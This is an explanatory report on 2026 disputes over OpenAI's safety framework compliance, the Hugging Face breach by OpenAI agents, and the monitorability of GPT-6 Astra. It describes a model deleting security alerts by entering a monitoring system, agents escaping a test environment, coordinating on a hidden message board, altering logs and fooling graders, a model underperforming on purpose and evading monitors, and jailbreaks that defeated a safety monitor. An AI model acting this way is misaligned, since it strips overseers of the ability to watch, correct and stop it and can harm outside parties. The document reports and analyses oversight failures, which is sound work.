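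An independent contractor can call the Attorney General's hotline, but without protection from retaliation. If her contract is governed by the law of an EU country, the Directive covers her. In California, her only protection would be the lab's promise under the Code, which covers only reports to the authorities. The federal bill would cover her, but not a researcher whose employer tests models in partnership with the lab. Gitau and colleagues consider such researchers among the people best placed to notice that a lab has misrepresented its results.

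Evaluators may have more time. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release, so an evaluator who found the fault in the first week would have about three weeks to raise it, if the lab had given them the version it planned to launch.

An outside watchdog does not need protection from retaliation, because the lab does not employ its staff. But on Monday it almost certainly does not know about the filter. An employee who told the watchdog would risk her job, and the watchdog might have to publish an allegation it could not verify.

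With good evidence, the group could write to the lab, the Attorney General and the AI Office, and go to the press, but none of them would have to reply by Thursday. The group could not sue under SB 53 or demand the lab's test results, and the state's incident portal would be the wrong place for its complaint. Without a leak, it would have to wait for the system card, as happened with the first allegation that a lab had violated SB 53, which concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

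## GPT-5.3-Codex: a watchdog alleges a broken safety rule

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. By 10 February the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by skipping a safeguard that the framework required for such a model.

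OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to the column beside it. They argued little about which safeguards the company had in place, because OpenAI had described them itself.

### From release to reply

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. The disputed safeguard concerns use inside the company, so any breach could have begun before the model's public release on 5 February.

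On release day, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had said GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI initially offered it only in Codex, its coding product, and not through the interface that lets other companies build on its models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released the same day, explained that past cyberattacks causing severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack and operating consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's benchmarks for all three. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model met the High threshold but could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

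In a note near the end of the card, OpenAI said that its framework was "ambiguous" about when a model needs misalignment safeguards, and explained what it had meant. The Midas Project made its allegation within days. Meanwhile the rollout continued, and on 9 February Altman announced that the model was becoming available in Cursor, GitHub and VS Code, three popular programming tools.

The next day, Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Fortune revised the article that day to make the denial more prominent.

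### The disputed passage

The version of the framework then in force dated from April 2025. It includes a table of what a model at each level can do, what severe harm could result and what safeguards OpenAI should have. For High cybersecurity capability, one of the safeguards required for "large-scale internal deployment" is protection "against misalignment" that meets the framework's High standard.

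The column on harm mentions autonomy, although the entry does not. OpenAI begins its warning there with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and says that models able to bypass its technical controls, such as monitoring or a sandbox (an isolated environment that confines a program), could undermine its ability to manage every other risk.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, well enough to cause serious harm such as a major cyberattack. This ability includes deceiving people when the plan requires it.

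In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that readers might think any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model required the safeguards. It had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy. The two readings lead to different results for GPT-5.3-Codex:

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards | The model has High cyber capability and is in large-scale internal use | The model has High cyber capability *and* long-range autonomy, and is in large-scale internal use |
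| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI needed them if internal use was large-scale | OpenAI did not need them, because it found no long-range autonomy |
| What could defeat OpenAI's defence | Evidence that its safeguards fell below the High standard | Evidence that the model had long-range autonomy |

Both readings depend on the scale of internal use, and the framework does not define "large-scale". OpenAI has not said how many of its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex before release. It did say it had built a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests that use was widespread. Its published defence addressed autonomy, not scale.

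OpenAI nearly conceded that its safeguards would be inadequate under the Midas Project's reading of the rule. It had begun monitoring internally deployed models five months earlier, but only asynchronously, reviewing their actions after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report".

To meet the framework's standard, OpenAI could instead have argued that the model was reliably aligned with human values, or that restricted permissions left it unable to do serious damage. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But it presented this as an encouraging sign, alongside a list of work it was accelerating, and did not publish a case that the safeguards were sufficient.

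### Which reading fits the text

The wording of the misalignment entry favours the Midas Project. Just above it, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "for external deployment". When OpenAI wanted a safeguard to apply only in certain circumstances, it wrote the limit into the entry. The misalignment entry already has one limit, "for large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have added a second there.

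OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better. The only misalignment risk described in that row of the table involves long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it selects safeguards by identifying the plausible ways a particular deployment could cause severe harm and finding protections against each. If a model cannot sustain a plan long enough to sabotage the company, there may be nothing for the safeguards to prevent. OpenAI also headed the column "guidelines", although most entries begin with "require".

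Two other parts of the framework support the Midas Project. One is a separate table of abilities that OpenAI studies but has not yet given formal risk levels. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, the table lists a report on "misalignment" safeguards as a potential response. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity entry would largely repeat this one. The overlap isn't conclusive, because company policies often repeat themselves and writing a report is not the same as having safeguards.

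The appendix on misalignment safeguards is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that it has dealt with the risk. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests for long-range autonomy. If the requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use this claim, because it would be false of every such model.

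The appendix also makes the Midas Project's reading less demanding than it first appears. OpenAI would not necessarily have had to build anything new for GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could have shown in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked long-range autonomy. In practice, the readings differ mostly over how much OpenAI has to prove. On its own reading, OpenAI need only conclude that a model lacks the ability, while the Midas Project's reading requires test results good enough to serve as a safeguard, which OpenAI admitted it did not have.

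### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed this. A proxy test measures something related to the ability in question. The system card's example is TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line.

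OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it, which makes the proxy results hard to interpret. Mowshowitz reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, compared with 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion, so that conclusion rested largely on its own staff's judgement.

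The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, and pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition, because a model can outperform every rival at working alone and still be unable to run a major cyberattack from start to finish.

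Tests by outsiders who had early access give some support to each side. The strongest evidence for OpenAI comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security of frontier models. It gave a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex a set of simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model often found a plausible way in, but consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. The model also sometimes asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue.

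The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, saw more persistence. In its tests, the model made meaningful progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work and was still finding new results after processing more than 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

OpenAI's own hacking tests also point towards greater autonomy. On a simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the attack scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, although one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

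In one of those scenarios, the model set off security alerts that blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route and closed it. The model then tried similar methods without success. This was not misalignment, because the model was supposed to be attacking the network. But bypassing a monitoring system is the ability OpenAI warns about in the disputed row of its table.

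Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted deceptively. When told to attempt sabotage, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these. However, Apollo used short sabotage tasks and did not test whether the model could hide its actions under realistic monitoring.

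Irregular's scenarios probably come closest to OpenAI's definition, because they required the model to plan and carry out an attack over several stages. On this evidence, OpenAI's conclusion was plausible but far from certain. When OpenAI faced similar uncertainty about cybersecurity, it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that level, but for autonomy it treated the lack of clear evidence as enough to conclude that the safeguards were not needed.

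Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's caution on cybersecurity and argued that it should have applied the same standard to autonomy. He described the missing finding as "High" autonomy, but the framework has no such level and does not require OpenAI to assume that a model has an ability it can't measure. Treating the two areas differently was therefore not a breach in itself, but it is hard to defend, especially since OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy in April 2025 as an area where it needed to develop better tests.

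Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, made a similar point when Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, criticised the ad hoc way Anthropic had decided to release Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Calvin called the criticism valid but asked why it did not apply "with at least equal force" to how OpenAI had assessed autonomy.

### Whether the wording was ambiguous

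Calvin also rejected OpenAI's claim that the criteria in its rule were ambiguous. He argued that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and was using the claim to avoid admitting this. After reading the documents, he wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz agreed, and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had investigated and found the company's explanations unconvincing.

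Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and has an interest in seeing it enforced. But Calvin's argument does not depend on private information, so readers can check it against the framework.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from an outside commentary written in April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in how the rule was read. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cybersecurity model, but qualifies this with "probably". In a footnote, it adds that the safeguards might apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". The commentary is critical of OpenAI and elsewhere calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety".

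A careful and hostile reader had noticed the ambiguity ten months before February 2026, so OpenAI did not invent it then. But that reader thought the Midas Project's interpretation was more likely, and OpenAI still had not changed the passage when the first High cybersecurity model arrived. The text was unclear enough to make OpenAI's reading possible, though the Midas Project's is better.

### A clarification on release day

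OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, which gave it some protection against a charge of concealment. It told readers about the potential problem before any watchdog raised it, and admitted the limits of both its monitoring and its autonomy tests. A company that discloses a gap is also in a better position to rely on SB 53's good-faith exemption than one that hides it.

That protection was incomplete. At the start of the card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher of the Midas Project points out that readers had to reach page 29 to learn that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction could reasonably have concluded that every safeguard for a High model was in place.

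The clarification was useful evidence for the critics. If OpenAI had "recently realized" that its wording was a problem, someone at the company knew before the launch that the published rule might require more than OpenAI was doing. Before the launch, OpenAI could have amended the framework, restricted the model's internal use or prepared a proper case that the safeguards were sufficient. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

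OpenAI presented the note as an explanation of what the rule had always meant. If accepted, that explanation also covers the internal use before 5 February, whereas an amendment made that day would have left the old wording in force for the earlier period. The framework has a procedure for changes, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal and leadership decides, but OpenAI left any rewording for a future version.

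Anthropic had handled a similar problem differently in May 2025, when it formally narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Critics could object to the change but could not easily allege that the release broke the revised standard. OpenAI kept its original wording and relied on an interpretation of it, so the Midas Project could still cite that wording.

The note also gave outsiders much of what they needed to make the allegation. If OpenAI had released the model without mentioning internal deployment, the Midas Project could have seen that the system card described no misalignment safeguards, but it could not have known whether the company had any. Mowshowitz worried that the law could punish OpenAI for making relatively strong commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A rival with vaguer rules and a shorter system card would have been harder to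 accuse.

### Why the allegation focused on this rule

Months before the allegation, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not ensure that OpenAI will carry out any particular safety practice. This limits which violations a watchdog can allege. The Midas Project needed a requirement with a definite trigger, and a High cybersecurity rating appeared to provide one.

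The safeguards against misuse by customers were a less promising target for an allegation, even though testers had found serious weaknesses in them. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, built a system to monitor conversations and required some users to verify their identity. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks to defeat the monitor and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a test set OpenAI had provided.

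OpenAI judged that the testers' jailbreaks did not need to delay the release and that its overall protections "sufficiently" reduced the risk. Mowshowitz thought this amounted to hoping that attackers would find the process inconvenient. But the framework lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient, so he could not point to a broken rule. The allegation about misalignment safeguards was easier to test, though it concerned a less immediate danger.

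### California's response and the promised rewording

The Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He said a company can write its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not break the plan or lie about it.

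This argument may have a gap, because OpenAI now uses a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. If it was already doing so in February, breaking the Preparedness Framework would not automatically have violated the law. The Midas Project would also have had to show that the Frontier Governance Framework included the disputed requirement, or that OpenAI had made a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

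Only California's Attorney General could bring a case. A representative told Nolan that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not comment on any potential or ongoing investigation, or even confirm or deny that one existed. The office could therefore be investigating OpenAI, or have decided not to, without the Midas Project or anyone else outside knowing.

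Mowshowitz doubted that the financial risk would have affected the launch. He wrote that he would not have delayed the model by even a day if a fine of a few million dollars had been his only concern. He saw more value in being able to say that OpenAI appeared to have broken the law, which is easier for the public to understand than a dispute over a company policy.

The rule soon mattered for more than a specialised coding product. On 5 March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes these protections as building on the approach used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

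OpenAI had promised to make its intended meaning "more explicit in future versions" of the framework. Yet in July, as the Hugging Face breach revived the dispute, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) still described misalignment safeguards as something a High rating was supposed to trigger. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

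## The Hugging Face breach: staff warnings before it and allegations after

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models. After the breach, outside critics argued that the models were dangerous enough that OpenAI's own framework required it to stop developing them.

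### The warning to executives

Greg Casar and other House Democrats described the employees' warning in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October, citing The New York Times. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the two employees, OpenAI did not keep a close enough watch on its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule.

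The fourth condition for an early check clearly failed. The employees knew about the weakness, raised it months ahead and took it to people with authority, but those people did not act. Constantin does not report which executives heard the warning, so it may not have reached anyone who could stop a release. But monitoring tests more closely is a much smaller step than delaying a launch, and an executive would not have needed Altman's powers to order it.

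The first condition is in some doubt too, because the employees may not have known that OpenAI was breaking its own rules. Poor monitoring violates OpenAI's framework only if the framework requires monitoring in that setting. The closest rule required misalignment safeguards for models rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project had cited it in February, and OpenAI disputed when it applied. As the letter describes it, the employees gave a specific warning but did not allege a rule violation. Executives can weigh a warning against a deadline, but they would find it harder to respond that way to a claim that the company was breaking its published rules, and possibly California law.

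In the executives' defence, they had no precedent for the breach, which OpenAI calls the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Staff at a large lab also raise many concerns, most of which do not lead to a breach at another company.

Even so, OpenAI's own findings support the employees' claims. In its 26 August technical report, the company wrote that it had mostly monitored models' reasoning when staff used them for coding, rather than in research work such as tests. It said its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late October, after replaying the events, it put the lead time at more than 30 hours. The replay is biased in the monitors' favour, because OpenAI expanded them after it knew what this attack looked like. But a day would have been ample time to switch off a test.

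A formal complaint might not have achieved more. OpenAI's process for safety concerns mainly checks that decision makers are informed, and executives reportedly had the information and chose to keep to the schedule. The employees could also have gone to California's Attorney General, but without a clear breach to report, their legal protection would have been uncertain.

### Signals that staff saw and leaders did not

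OpenAI's technical report does not mention the two employees, but it describes several occasions when staff or security tools detected models getting around their restrictions during training or testing.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw a model using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
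| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, blocked some routes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same kind of test | Investigated, stopped the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

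The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these signals. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not work out that its models were involved until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

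These signals failed as an early check at a different point from the employees' warning. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of it or its significance. The third condition failed because the information had not reached the people who most needed it. The responders also had to make a quick judgement about a test designed to see how well models could hack.

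OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the dates as the most interesting part of the report.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the warnings

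OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July and promised a technical report, with the board's Safety and Security Committee overseeing the review. Within three days, it faced growing calls to say more, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). The report that followed describes in detail what the models did but includes much less about the people who were supposed to be watching them.

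A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that the report contains almost none of the models' own words "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either". The missing employee reasoning matters more for judging the warnings. The report states that on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, but not what they knew, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the release schedule affected the decision. If the schedule did affect it, the pressure that the two employees reportedly met from executives was also shaping decisions further down the company.

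OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the incident. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying the models' records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist who had criticised Anthropic's security change. Their analysis runs to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

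But the investigators' conclusions were about the models. The published analysis says it covers 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that OpenAI had defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July. Both periods begin after the internal team's sighting in May and well after the employees' warning. The shorter period also excludes the decision of 27 June. The investigators could see how the models had cheated but had no reason to ask who had predicted trouble.

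Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August with questions about its cybersecurity incidents, and the company replied on 31 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. The October letter added that the reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings. Congress and the public therefore learned of the warnings from a newspaper rather than from any of the company's three accounts (the July disclosure, the technical report and the August reply).

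### Whether the models were Critical

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It had published no rating for the other, the unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would put Critical safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought "a plain reading" of the Critical definition covered the models. He pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy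 Network, argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

This compliance allegation was serious because a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt development. A model can qualify as Critical either by exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The table compares both criteria with what OpenAI later reported.

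| Part of the definition | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| **First route:** acts without human help | The models worked for days and nobody directed them | Yes |
| Builds working exploits for unknown flaws | They exploited several in software that OpenAI ran, and found more weaknesses at Hugging Face | Yes |
| "Of all severity levels" | They gained full control of some machines, but the only attack on an operating system's core that OpenAI describes used a publicly known flaw | Unclear |
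| In many well-defended critical systems | They broke through defences at OpenAI and Hugging Face; their access elsewhere relied on leaked credentials or an application with no login | Doubtful |
| **Second route:** a new attack strategy, from start to finish | They combined flaws, stolen credentials and public tools into a complete attack | Arguable |
| Against a well-defended target | OpenAI says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" | Yes, on OpenAI's description |
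| With only a general goal | They had test problems to solve, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face | Yes |

Johnston himself raised the doubt about severity. The first route refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and he thought OpenAI might say that this includes the most serious kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, leaves the doubt unresolved. It describes models using a kernel flaw to take over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but the flaw was already public and the models had adapted an existing exploit rather than discovering one.

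The word "many" is a bigger obstacle on the first route, because two organisations are not obviously many. It is also debatable whether a site that hosts AI models is a critical system. A framework meant to prevent disasters should not require a model to breach many organisations before it meets the definition. But the definition concerns what a model can do, and one incident is limited evidence of how widely it could repeat the breach.

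The second route avoids both problems because it does not mention severity or the number of targets. The dispute there is over how new the attack was. OpenAI writes that the agents behaved much like traditional attackers who coordinate, and that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". On that view, a new kind of attacker used familiar methods. But the same report describes the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape" and says they combined public tools in unexpected ways. The company would find it hard to argue that none of this was novel.

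OpenAI could also offer the weak defence that many copies of the models had pooled their discoveries, while the definition is about a single model. The company itself attributes the main chain of attack to the research model, and anyone who had that model could run many copies of it. The fact that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test does not help its case either, because it rates models by their full ability.

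The critics had a strong case that the research model was Critical by the second route, but a much weaker one by the first. The case against GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker still. One copy ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine, but it repeated a technique others had already used, and Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to reach further.

### OpenAI's answer on classification

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and referred to the upcoming technical report. That report says the Safety Advisory Group was among the bodies that reviewed the investigation and the fixes, but it gives neither model a rating.

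OpenAI came closest to answering this in early September, when it named a later model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical. That implies it had not designated the July research model Critical before then. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as how it interpreted the word "many", but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot assess them.

OpenAI had been more cautious in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard in July, it would probably have treated the research model as Critical, because the second route would have been very hard to rule out after the attack on Hugging Face.

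OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required for this model. It reported shutting down all work with the model's family by 23 July, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and stopped work on models derived from it. Altman said on a podcast that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

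The missing rating still matters because OpenAI made these changes in response to a security incident and could end them when it chose. Under the Critical rule, it would first have had to specify the safeguards and security standards such a model needs. Outsiders could then have asked to see those standards and complained if OpenAI resumed without them. Calvin was asking for this when he raised the question of safeguards, and a temporary pause did not provide it.

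### The February argument after July

The breach also changed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI had relied on the model's lack of long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now.

His question does not prove that OpenAI was wrong in February. The research model came later, and OpenAI had trained it specifically to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.3-Codex had lost track of its plans in tests of much simpler attacks. But by July OpenAI could no longer rely on its February defence, because a model had bypassed the controls meant to contain it, the danger described in the disputed part of the framework.

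OpenAI still had two possible defences. One is that the rule covers "large-scale internal deployment", and the company says only a small number of its staff used the research model. But Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents using the message board between 7 and 13 July. The framework does not define scale as either the number of people using a model or the number of copies running. For a model that acts on its own, the number of copies seems a better measure of how much damage it could do.

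The second possible defence is that testing a model is not deploying it. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words, because nobody was using these agents to get work done. On this reading, though, the framework required the safeguards when employees used a model to write code, with people reading much of the output, but not when large numbers of copies practised hacking overnight. OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in roughly this way, and the two employees had reportedly described this gap.

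GPT-5.6 Sol had a High rating and OpenAI had already released it to customers, so neither problem applies to it. But it played a smaller part in the attack, so the breach is weaker evidence that Sol had long-range autonomy. Johnston's allegation would have been strongest against a model as widely used as Sol and as persistent as the research model. OpenAI has not published enough about either model to show whether one of them was both.

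### Why internal use escapes outside scrutiny

Almost everything a lab must publish about a model is due at release. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so it had no deadline for publishing a system card, and outsiders could not compare the model's safeguards with the framework. Before the breach, a watchdog would have had no reason to know the model existed.

The law leaves a similar gap, since California and the EU both tie their main reports on a model's safeguards to its release. The Next Web notes that European reporting rules may not cover the research model, even though it did most of the hacking.

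Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, discussed the problem at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Chan said that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents but did not name one. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

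Labs have a legitimate reason to turn off some safeguards during a test. A filter that blocks hacking, for example, would prevent a lab from measuring how well a model can hack, which it must know to rate the model. But this reason does not apply to monitors that alert someone if the model leaves the test, because they need not affect the score. OpenAI's defence that it had disabled its safeguards on purpose therefore explains only part of what went wrong.

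Chan also said that the evaluations labs publish may not represent how they use a model. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems while trying to solve a hacking problem. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Readers of a system card that accurately describes the safer version could therefore learn very little about the one running inside the company.

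Even insiders may struggle to see what a model is doing. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to cover their tracks, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI confirms that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs. It says none of the attempts it found changed the records its monitors see, and that the models were mostly trying to fool automated graders rather than people.

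OpenAI has since given staff more power to intervene. It aims to monitor every task in which a model can use tools, and to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of anything concerning. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. Under a rule like this, the responders on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue, rather than just decide that stopping it was unnecessary.

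OpenAI also promises to handle reports from employees who notice a model misbehaving and to clarify who can pause a test. But the two employees complained that nobody was watching properly, which is harder to turn into an alert than a model's misbehavior. An executive who hears that complaint can still reply that the schedule comes first, and the plan does not require anyone to report that reply to the board or an outside body. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment again, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

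## GPT-6 Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

Days after that pause, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier, amid warnings from researchers that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Outsiders led the public argument over GPT-6 Astra, but the objections to GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI's own researchers, and the public heard about them only after the company had made its decision.

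### What "harder to monitor" means

Before a reasoning model answers, it writes out intermediate steps, mostly in ordinary language, called its chain of thought. A person or another AI model can read this text for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. "Monitorability" is how reliably such a reader would notice those signs. Monitorability falls if the model can solve more of a problem without writing anything down, or can control what it writes. OpenAI used recurrent depth in Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model runs its calculations through part of its network several times before producing the next piece of text, and that the extra passes produce no text to read.

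### The week of the release

The technique became public through a leak. The Information's original story appeared on 1 or 2 September, and its article *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) is dated 2 September. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, the original story relied on "a person with knowledge of Astra's development" and said the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI promised, on the day the original story came out, to deploy Astra with extra monitoring of its chain of thought.

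Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, responding to the story before he had seen Astra's system card, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what they had done. The story suggested that Astra made only limited use of the technique, but Greenblatt mainly feared that OpenAI would extend it until a model did almost all its reasoning out of sight.

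Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on Wednesday 2 September, about four hours after the story broke. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the number of steps Astra computes before it writes something was within a factor of two of the number for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He also acknowledged that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on the new design.

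OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. It went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledged that monitorability had fallen. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. According to Semafor, Greenblatt wrote that day that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

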